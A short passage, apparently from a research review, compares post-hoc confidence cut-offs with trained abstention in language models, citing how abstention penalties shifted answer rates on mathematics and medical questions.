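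A developer can move a cut-off at any time to make a model answer more or fewer questions. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstention, equivalent to penalties between about 0.3 and 3, changed the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 reduced the share of mathematics problems answered only from 94% to 92%, but the share of medical questions answered fell from 54% to 21%. Much higher penalties made the mathematics models abstain more often too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a cut-off still performs comparably to learned abstention at such penalties. Neither comparison included a model trained to decline the questions on which its own samples disagree.
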